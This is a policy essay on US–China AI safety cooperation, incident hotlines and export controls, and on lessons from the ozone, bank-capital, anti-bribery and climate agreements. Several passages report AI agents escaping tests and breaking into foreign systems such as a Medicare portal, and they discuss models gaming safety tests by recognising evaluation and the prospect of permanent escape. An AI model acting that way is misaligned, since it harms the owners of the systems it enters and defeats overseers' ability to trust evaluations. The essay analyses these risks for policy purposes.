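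In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers far fewer decisions than an agreement on all military decisions would, but it is easier to interpret because launching a nuclear weapon is a single, recognisable act. Armies already use AI for many smaller tasks, such as analysing intelligence and identifying objects in drone images, and it is hard to say when these become military decisions.

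Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless their governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target is involved in the decision, but may approve the target without assessing it.

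*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an observer who sees a missile hit a building can't tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. For now, the understanding may be most useful to officials in each country who already want stricter rules for their own forces.

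### The November round and the Miami summit

The two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN. Their teams had been discussing the agenda and who would take part. There seems to be no public report that the round took place. It may have been held quietly or delayed by a few weeks, and neither would matter much. It would be a bad sign if China had cancelled it in response to new American chip controls.

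Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies, which the United States is hosting in Miami in mid-December. Published expectations for the meeting mostly concern trade. The two leaders still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and decide whether to extend a tariff truce that expires on 10 January. Neither government seems to have announced any plans for AI in Miami, though Trump could explain his "joint guardrails" there.

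### How would a warning travel?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital is the sort of incident the two sides would probably focus on. If an American company's agent did this in Shanghai, a warning would have to go through five steps:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
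2. The company tells the US government.
3. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on.
4. The US government warns the Chinese government.
5. Chinese officials tell the hospital how to stop the damage.

The September agreement deals only with the fourth step. Each country has to arrange the earlier steps itself, and neither has done so fully.

A hotline depends first on the company's own monitoring to detect an incident. OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, and no hotline could have helped during that time. Detection is even harder with open weights, because the developer sees much less of how people use the model. Several of China's best models have open weights, so a hotline may work less well for Chinese models than for American ones, even if Beijing cooperates fully.

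The second step lacks a firm legal basis in the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin write in a commentary published by the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary White House accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify regulators.

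The administration also has a working group, the Super Intelligence Force, which is designing ways for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out that it isn't a regulator. Companies will probably report an incident anyway if the victim is likely to find out, so the law matters more when a company could keep the incident secret.

China has the opposite problem. Its government has wide powers over technology companies, so it could probably get a report by asking. But the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, share responsibility for AI, and no central body handles AI safety. Some of these agencies lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at private institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records.

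Both governments also need people who can judge the reports they receive. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing centre, at $15 million, though American developers released 59 notable models last year. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, and British developers released only one.

The third step requires the two governments to agree on a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. By that standard, a breach like the one in Australia would justify a warning if it happened in the United States or China. Chan expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, which such a breach would probably not meet. A low threshold might produce so many warnings that officials stop paying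 attention. A high one might leave the channel unused, and therefore untested, until a crisis.

The two governments have not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should quickly hear of any incident involving the control of nuclear weapons. Most other alerts could presumably go between the two countries' technical staff.

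Even a well-staffed channel would work only if both sides were willing to use it. A warning might reveal what a country's newest model can do, or embarrass a company that the government wants to protect. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The receiving side would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could call it an accident. Technical records of the incident could help convince the other side, but they are likely to be the most sensitive information involved.

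### Chips, models and minerals

Both governments are also taking or threatening measures that make cooperation harder. The United States limits which chips China can buy, and on 16 November it issued the rule on renting them through other countries. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls "second tier". He said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

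The American government is divided over selling American chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured it, while Bessent has been more cautious. According to KJZZ, Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted to sell only "older chips". He said he would accept selling none, but thought China would then make its own. Chinese negotiators therefore can't be sure how long the present limits will last.

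American restrictions also apply to models. In June, foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models was suspended. This went further than a chip rule in one respect, because it stopped people from using a finished system. Because the restriction was based on nationality, it also affected people from friendly countries.

Americans also accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models, including through distillation. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property and the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the September summit's agenda. The accusation makes safety cooperation harder, because an American laboratory that thinks a Chinese competitor is copying its models will be reluctant to share its testing methods with that competitor.

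China's main leverage is over minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. These materials are important for electronics and weapons. After the chip rule of 16 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths, metals used in products such as electric motors, but this would probably end the trade truce.

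### Do controls buy time or cost trust?

People who support export controls for safety reasons argue that the controls give careful developers more time. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), the AI policy researchers Miles Brundage and Grace Werner partly agree. They conclude that controls on chips and chip-making equipment have, on balance, slowed China's progress, but they think the controls can only delay China's development of very powerful AI.

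Extra time makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety. Amodei would use part of the American lead to slow down, but the administration has no rule requiring companies to do so. If companies use every extra month to build more capable systems, the controls may still help the United States compete with China but do little to prevent an accident in an American laboratory.

The evidence that export controls destroy trust is also mixed. The United States issued its new chip rule only three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, breaking almost five decades of precedent, and called for more cooperation on AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China's priority is to stop a "spiral" of further controls, and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so. If she is right, the controls are one of China's reasons to keep talking.

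That reason would disappear if Beijing concluded that the controls would keep tightening whatever it did. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators already expected more controls before the September summit. A new American Congress takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are signalling strongly that they will push for strict controls on AI chips.

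The two sides also need more trust for some agreements than for others. Each side benefits from hearing about an accident even if it distrusts the other, so the incident channel could survive a quarrel over chips. A joint limit on training would be much harder to keep, because each side would have to believe what the other said about its models and computing power. Brundage and Werner think the two countries would probably have to track the use of computing power to verify such commitments. Export controls could make this harder in the long run by giving China a reason to replace American chips with its own, which Washington knows less about.

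Chip controls seem worth keeping if the United States uses part of its lead for safety and if China could get some relief in return for verifiable commitments. Neither condition seems to hold now. The controls have not stopped the talks, but they have probably made more ambitious agreements less likely.

### How much more could they agree?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can produce. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. He still thinks the dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks, VOA reports.

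The Shenzhen meeting hasn't yet proved him wrong. It produced an unwritten military understanding and a promise of guardrails that nobody has described. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University likewise expects summit diplomacy to bring no substantive change in relations, and warns against "excessive illusions" about it.

Others are more hopeful. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), written after the May summit, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that Trump's preference for narrow deals based on shared interests could make an agreement on AI risks easier, because he cares less than earlier presidents about promoting a liberal international order. Events so far partly support them, since Trump has agreed to an incident channel with China even though he rejects global rules.

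Who attends the talks may also affect what they achieve. When the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade, according to Brookings. The new dialogue could easily do the same, since a Treasury secretary and a vice premier run it within the trade talks. Their seniority should help when decisions need the two presidents' approval, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the work on AI.

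Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, proposes that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. The proposal has some basis, since Bessent wants to exchange testing methods and China already requires security assessments for many public AI services. Lee and Hedlin report that Beijing has also sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

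They add that the Chinese company Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, are preparing a system that sorts models into three categories. Developers could fully publish a green model, but they would release a yellow one in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back a red one until a review was complete. If Chinese developers adopted this system, it could make their open-weight models much safer, although it might delay some of the releases that have won them users abroad.

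The American government would struggle to promise something similar because it has no law requiring companies to test their models before release. Lee and Hedlin therefore want both countries to start with domestic reforms that each can make without the other's agreement. Congress could require developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within a few days, and Beijing could choose one agency to receive such reports from Chinese companies. These changes would do little harm to either country's competitive position, and without them officials may have no information to share through the channel.

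## When have rival countries accepted costly common rules before?

In many earlier negotiations, governments worried about handicapping their own firms but sometimes agreed to strict rules anyway. Between 1987 and 1997, the United States helped create common rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, bank capital and bribery. Yet in 1997 the US Senate opposed a climate treaty, partly because it would have exempted China.

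### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists in California suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. A spray can used in Ohio would thin the ozone over Australia too, so almost everyone who used CFCs would also be harming other people.

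By the end of the 1970s, US federal agencies had phased out most CFCs in spray cans, while the main European producers could go on selling them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont, the largest of them, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. The industry now had more factories than it needed, and prices didn't rise in real terms for more than a decade.

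DuPont opposed further rules on CFCs and stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were on sale. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international agreement to limit CFCs. It said that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if companies had a reason to make them.

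Maxwell and Briscoe give several reasons for the change. DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer. Its managers also expected strict American rules with or without a treaty, and a treaty would bind their European competitors too. Finally, a treaty would create a market for substitutes, which DuPont could not do by itself. The managers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with fewer companies able to make them.

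It is less clear how strict a treaty DuPont wanted. Smith (1998) says the company lobbied to strengthen the agreement. But on the day governments adopted it, a DuPont spokeswoman said there was no need for the cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. The company seems to have cared more about having an international rule than about how strict it was.

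The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise. The United States had asked for a 95% cut in CFCs, but the protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% by mid-1994 and by another 30% by mid-1999. Developing countries got a ten-year exemption, and the Soviet Union could finish the factories it was building.

The treaty also made it expensive to stay outside. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those too, unless a member objected. A country that stayed out to export cheap CFC refrigerators would therefore lose many of its customers, unless it obeyed the limits anyway and supplied the data to prove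 it.

China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after rich members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries. Small producers, especially in poorer countries, still lost business because they couldn't make the more complicated substitutes. DuPont also lost some of the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, and Congress taxed some of the extra profits from scarce CFCs.

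In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then scientists had firmer evidence of damage to the ozone layer, and Congress was considering a law stricter than the Montreal Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) credits the chemical industry with helping to make the treaty a success after first opposing it.

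Countries have now phased out more than 99% of the substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992. At its peak, the amount of missing ozone was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average, although weather also affects the hole's size in any one year. However, the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that these leaks are delaying the recovery.

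### Bank capital and Japan

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that has lent $100 million and has $8 million of capital can lose $8 million and still repay its depositors. More capital makes a bank safer, but it also makes lending more expensive, because owners expect a higher return than depositors do.

After several Latin American governments stopped repaying their debts in 1982, Congress told regulators to make American banks hold more capital. The banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese competitors, which held less capital and made over a third of the world's international loans during the 1980s. They wanted those competitors to face the same requirement.

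In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard for bank capital. New York and London were the most important financial centres for foreign banks, so Japanese banks might have to meet a standard that Japan hadn't helped to write. Japan entered the negotiations, and in July 1988 regulators from 12 countries completed the Basel capital accord. By the end of 1992, international banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their loans and other assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

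Although the accord was not a treaty, each regulator enforced it on its own banks. A bank that fell short risked difficulty getting permission to expand abroad, so compliance was in effect a condition of access to foreign markets.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians proposed the Basel Accord to resolve a conflict at home between voters, who wanted tougher rules for banks, and the banks, which wanted to stay competitive. An international standard could satisfy both groups by shifting part of the cost onto foreign banks. Oatley and Nabors add that governments agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to remove the option of keeping the status quo. Their account differs from economists' usual explanation, which is that every country gains from such agreements.

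This account fits the order of events well, but the accord could have both shifted costs to Japan and made banking safer. Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. This made the 8% target easy to meet while Japanese share prices were rising. After the market crashed in 1990, the banks lost much of that capital and the rule became a burden.

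Large banks in the main industrial countries raised their average capital ratio from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But they also learned to take more risk with the same capital, for instance by moving loans into separate companies that the rule barely covered. The accord and its successor didn't prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Bribes

In 1977, after hundreds of American companies had admitted making questionable payments, Congress made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials. Hardly any other country had such a law, and in Germany and France a company could even deduct a foreign bribe from its taxable income. A German company could therefore pay a minister $5 million for a contract when its American competitor could not. American exporters asked Congress to soften the law or get other countries to adopt similar ones. In 1988 Congress narrowed the law and asked the president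 to seek an anti-bribery agreement within the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

European governments had little reason to give up an advantage, and the negotiations took most of another decade. Pressure from the Clinton administration helped. A series of corruption scandals in Europe, which made it embarrassing to defend bribery, probably helped too. Countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in February 1999.

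Each member of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention has to make foreign bribery a crime, and other members inspect how well it enforces its law. No country can veto the findings, and the reports are public, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). But the inspectors can't impose fines, and the convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's import ban.

Enforcement has been patchy. By the end of 2024, members had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings. That is about 12 companies a year across 46 countries, 16 of which had reported no sanctions of any kind. Criminal sanctions on individuals have slowed, from about 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year since. Belga News Agency reported in 2025 that Belgian courts had convicted only five people since 2013 and that no company had faced sanctions.

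The OECD treats the 16 countries' record as a failure to apply the convention properly. Some of them may have few convictions because their companies are honest, but this is hard to believe of all 16. China has never joined, so American exporters still compete with companies outside the agreement.

The United States has itself become less committed to banning foreign bribery. In February 2025, according to anticor.world, Trump paused new investigations under the US ban on the ground that it put American companies at a disadvantage, a complaint exporters had also made in the 1970s. The Justice Department resumed investigations four months later under narrower guidelines.

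### Kyoto and the 95–0 vote

On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution proposed by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It said that if the climate treaty to be negotiated in Kyoto that December made rich countries limit their greenhouse gases, it also had to give developing countries specific commitments "within the same compliance period", and that the treaty must not seriously harm the American economy. The resolution wasn't binding, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

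Hagel's case in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) was largely about competitiveness. He argued that industry would move to developing countries with weaker standards and keep polluting there. A draft study for the Energy Department had looked at six industries, including steel, cement and chemicals, and found that limits would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty. Manufacturers, farmers and trade unions had told Hagel's subcommittee that the treaty would do great damage. Hagel also said scientists had not established that there was a problem.

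Not everyone who voted for the resolution agreed with him. John Kerry defended the science of global warming at length, but thought it unfair to put the United States at a disadvantage. Byrd wanted China included because it was about to build many power stations, and he said it made no sense to let it build inefficient ones that would be expensive to clean up later.

The Kyoto Protocol failed the Senate's first condition because it set limits only for industrial countries. It would have required the United States to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, and Canada withdrew in 2011. Hagel had warned that China would be the largest producer of greenhouse gases by 2015, and China became the largest emitter of carbon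 dioxide around 2006.

The exemption for developing countries can't be the whole explanation. Montreal gave them ten extra years, so it would probably have failed the same test, yet the Senate approved it 83–0 in 1988. But Montreal's exemption had an end date, and the treaty would have cost Americans little even if no other country had joined. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces much of the difference to what the United States expected to gain from each treaty, and argues that acting alone on ozone was worthwhile for the United States.

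Estimates from the time show why. The Los Angeles Times reported that each 1% of ozone lost would let in 2% more ultraviolet light, and that each extra 1% of ultraviolet could cause 30,000 more cases of skin cancer in the United States, so a 1% ozone loss could cause 60,000. An industry group estimated that freezing CFC use would cost $1 billion between 1988 and 2000. According to a newspaper article that Hagel placed in the record, merely holding American greenhouse gas emissions at their 1990 level could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That was an opponent's estimate, but even supporters of Kyoto expected it to cost much more than Montreal.

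In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Magraw (2011) replies that Sunstein plays down how different the two problems are and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. He thinks governments also act for other reasons. The Senate debate gives him some support, since Kerry's objection was about fairness and would have applied to a cheaper treaty too.

### What did the agreements have in common?

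The three successful agreements resemble one another less than one might expect.

| Condition | Montreal | Basel | Anti-bribery | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms to regulate | Yes | Fairly few | No | No |
| Something profitable to sell instead | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Conduct that outsiders can check | Yes | Mostly | Poorly | Mostly |
| Loss of business for countries outside | Yes | Yes | No | No |
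| Agreement on the harm | Growing | Yes | In public, at least | Disputed in the Senate |
| American rules already in force | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Anti-Bribery Convention meets the fewest conditions of the three and has the weakest record, which suggests that the conditions matter, though four cases can't show which matters most. The condition in the last row deserves more attention than it usually gets because it changes what firms want. As with the Brussels effect, a company that already has to obey a rule wants its competitors to obey it too. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

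The United States has no federal law of this kind on frontier AI, though a few states do. If the pattern holds, American developers would push much harder for international rules once Congress had passed national ones. This is a reason not to wait for an international agreement before regulating at home, at least with rules that would only slightly reduce the American lead over China.

### Few producers, easy copying

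AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. Fewer than half a dozen big companies dominated CFC production in the 1980s, and there are not many more frontier AI developers today. Two governments have authority over most of these developers.

But someone who wanted a tonne of CFCs had to buy it or build a factory, and could use it only once. Anyone can copy an AI model with published weights at almost no cost and run it as often as they like. Stopping production in 1996 would have steadily reduced the supply of CFCs, whereas an agreement to stop publishing dangerous weights would not affect weights already published.

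### Could careful developers profit?

DuPont could give up CFCs because it had something else to sell to the same customers. Some AI safety rules might work similarly. If a rule banned poorly contained agents, customers might pay more for well-contained ones, and the developers best at containing agents would gain.

No such swap exists when the useful ability is also the dangerous one. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help both those who repair it and those who attack it, and a version that can't find them is useful to neither. A limit on training would be even harder to profit from, since it restricts what developers compete on.

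Coalition members who support common rules for profit could also divide the United States and China. American developers would benefit from an international rule against cheap open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Chinese officials would see that as quickly as Japanese officials saw what the capital rules meant for Japan's banks.

### Would anyone notice cheating?

CFC factories were large, and the industry already had a system for reporting what it made. Scientists could also measure the gases in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that the level of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected, and a year later they traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government had either missed the violation or not reported it. The emissions then fell.

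Air sampling can't reveal how a laboratory trains or uses its models. Outsiders may notice a large data centre from its buildings and electricity demand, but they can't see what its chips are doing. Internal use of AI agents is more like bribery, in which both parties want to keep quiet and the victim may never know. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI told it. If an agreement relies on each government to look for wrongdoing by its own companies, some governments may never punish any, as the sixteen countries without a bribery sanction show.

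Under the Basel accords, bank examiners could check the capital ratio, so banks found ways to meet it without reducing their risk. An AI agreement based on test scores would similarly tempt developers to train models to pass the tests, which is easier when models can recognise that they are being tested.

### Whose market?

Japanese banks had to be in New York and London to compete internationally. Chinese AI developers need the American market less, because they have a huge one at home and customers in many other countries. Shutting them out of the United States would reduce their sales somewhat and further protect American developers from competition, but it probably wouldn't persuade Beijing to limit training.

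Under the Montreal Protocol, a country outside the treaty could regain its trade by obeying the limits. The chip controls give a Chinese laboratory no such reason to adopt a safety test, because adopting even the strictest one would not entitle it to buy more chips. Chips still look like better leverage than access to American customers, since China needs advanced chips much more.

A group of other countries could try to put pressure on both powers by keeping models that hadn't passed a common test out of their markets. The difficulty is that Washington might retaliate, since it has threatened tariffs over much milder digital rules. The United States had the strongest market in 1987 and wanted that year's agreement, whereas today it is one of the countries that others would have to persuade.

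### Is there an ozone hole for AI?

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before the science was settled. When they signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and DuPont was still saying that there was no immediate danger. The strongest evidence came in the following months. Governments acted on a frightening discovery and then tightened the treaty when the evidence improved, so disagreement among AI researchers doesn't rule out a modest first agreement.

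The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are the closest AI has come to an event like the discovery of the ozone hole. They show that agents can escape from tests and enter foreign computers, but not that a future system could escape for good, which is the danger researchers disagree about most. The ozone hole also led everyone to the same remedy, fewer CFCs, whereas someone frightened by a rogue agent may want slower development or may want the most careful country to get ahead faster.

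Countries also had more time to reach and carry out the earlier agreements. The ozone treaty came about two and a half years after the ozone hole was announced, and members then had more than a decade to complete their first cuts. Banks had over four years to raise their capital. The bribery convention came twenty years after the American law. By contrast, the United States leads China in AI by only months.

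Most of the countries that had to agree on banks and bribery were allies, and none of the three rules affected who would win a war. The Soviet Union could accept limits on refrigerants during the Cold War without weakening its army. Limits on frontier AI might weaken China's army or America's, so the earlier agreements are a better guide to rules on accident reports and safety tests than to a cap on what the best models can do.

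## What agreement could protect safety without penalising those who comply?

Governments can limit what complying firms lose to foreign competitors by keeping the burden of compliance small, by putting those who stay outside the agreement at a disadvantage, or by promising restraint only if their rivals accept it too. The table lists four designs that use these methods, from least to most demanding.

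| Design | What members must do | Who pays | What happens to a country outside | What others must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests with mutual recognition | Accept one another's test certificates | Developers, who pay the testers | Its firms need a separate test for each market | That the testers are competent and honest |
| Certification of countries | Enforce safety laws that meet a common minimum | Governments, regulated firms and customers who lose cheap imports | It loses exports and perhaps chips | That each member enforces its laws |
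| Conditional commitments | Nothing until the named rivals join, then whatever all of them have promised | Nobody at first, then firms in every member country | If it is a named rival, the agreement never starts | That the rivals keep the same promise |
| Limits on training | Keep every training run below a set amount of computing | The leading powers fund the inspectors, while developers and chip owners lose business | It gets no chips and may face sanctions or worse | Where AI chips are and what they are doing |

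### Test once, sell everywhere

Under mutual recognition, a product that has passed an approved test in one member country can be sold in the others without retesting. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) explains that two international networks, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, already make this possible in other fields, and argues that they must extend it to AI. Their members are accreditation bodies, which check the testers. If France's body trusts Japan's, a French regulator can accept a certificate from an Osaka laboratory that no French official has visited.

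The biggest gain from mutual recognition for a frontier developer would probably be time. If ten countries each required a two-week test and a developer had to take the tests one after another, testing would last 20 weeks, which is most of a six-month capability lead. If the countries accepted each other's results, it would last only two weeks. Certified firms would also find it easier to enter foreign markets, so even a firm from a country outside the agreement might choose to take the test.

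Mutual recognition creates a new opportunity for regulatory arbitrage, however, because a developer could take its model to the most lenient approved laboratory and every member would have to accept the result. Members could limit this by sending the same deliberately flawed model to all the laboratories and dropping those that miss the flaw. But the design would not cover agents that a company uses only internally, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, or developers that don't want customers in the member countries.

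### Certifying countries instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not firms or individual AI projects. It would check whether a country's rules meet international standards and whether the country enforces them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so a member that broke either one would lose its own certificate.

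In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack propose an international AI organisation that borrows from the bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, has no courts or police, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then become wary of doing business with them. Trager, Kreps and Harack think a few major countries could start the AI organisation and draw in others through trade. Their proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so it wouldn't settle the most sensitive questions between the United States and China.

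The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer can't tell from a shirt whether the factory used an uncertified model to plan production. If members assumed that most factories use AI, they would have to ban nearly all trade with an uncertified country, and few governments would do that. A ban on AI services and products that contain AI, such as cars and robots, would be more practical, but it would put less pressure on outsiders.

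### How large must the penalty be?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lax country gets 4 against a strict one. Suppose the strict country closes its market to the lax one, which lowers the lax country's payoff by 1.5, to 2.5. Two lax countries don't penalise each other, so they still get 2 each.

| With the penalty | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A lax | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

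Each country now does better by matching the other's choice, whether strict or lax. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both countries could stay lax indefinitely. A should choose strict rules only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. In general, the probability required is 1 divided by the penalty, so a penalty of 2 would reduce it to one-half.

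With more countries, the agreement needs enough members to start. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each country's payoffs depend in the same way on the share of the other nine that are strict. If six countries start the agreement, each has only five strict partners and would do better by leaving, so the agreement may collapse. If seven start it, they can just hold together, because each has six strict partners and gains nothing by leaving. The other three countries would then do better by joining, so the agreement may grow to include all ten.

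Closing a market also hurts the country that closes it. If a strict country loses half a point by giving up a lax country's cheap goods, A needs a three-quarters chance that B will be strict, rather than a two-thirds chance, to make strictness its better choice.

Real countries differ in market size, and an agreement among those with large markets needs fewer members. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. They would open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They could also share testing facilities, which would help members with little expertise. American developers would find it hard to give up so many customers, but American tariffs could raise the policy's cost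 well above the half point in the example.

### Restraint that depends on a rival

A government can also promise to adopt strict rules only once certain rivals have done so. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, recommends a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and thinks it could work even if the two countries don't trust each other.

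A conditional promise changes B's choice in the original table, even without a penalty. There, B could get 4 by being lax while A was strict. If A will be strict only when B is, B can get only 3 if both are strict or 2 if both are lax, so it should be strict. Congress could apply this logic in a law requiring three months of tests before the release of any frontier model. The law would take effect only when the president confirmed that China enforced the same rule, so American firms would lose nothing while they waited.

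An agreement that takes effect only after every named country ratifies it could be delayed indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, still haven't ratified it. An AI agreement should therefore name only the countries whose absence would defeat its purpose. For frontier models, those may be just the United States and China.

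A conditional promise also works only if each side can quickly discover that the other has broken it. Suppose the points in the original table are monthly. A country that cheats gains one extra point a month until the other side notices, then loses one a month because both countries are lax. Its gain is wiped out after two months if the other side notices within one, but only after two years if noticing takes a year. Since the United States leads China by only about six to nine months, a year of undetected cheating could decide the race.

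### A limit on training

The strictest design would stop countries from training more powerful models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft treaty for such a halt, which could last for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction.

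The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs need no approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about three times the limit. Companies could keep running their existing models but could do only limited further training on them.

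The United States and China would control the agreement through vetoes on its Executive Council, whose members would fund the regular budget. Developers would bear much larger costs, because they could no longer sell better models. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful abilities and impose costs on financial markets. Other countries could join and keep using AI chips under supervision. Those that stayed out could not normally buy chips or chip-making equipment, and if they tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the work.

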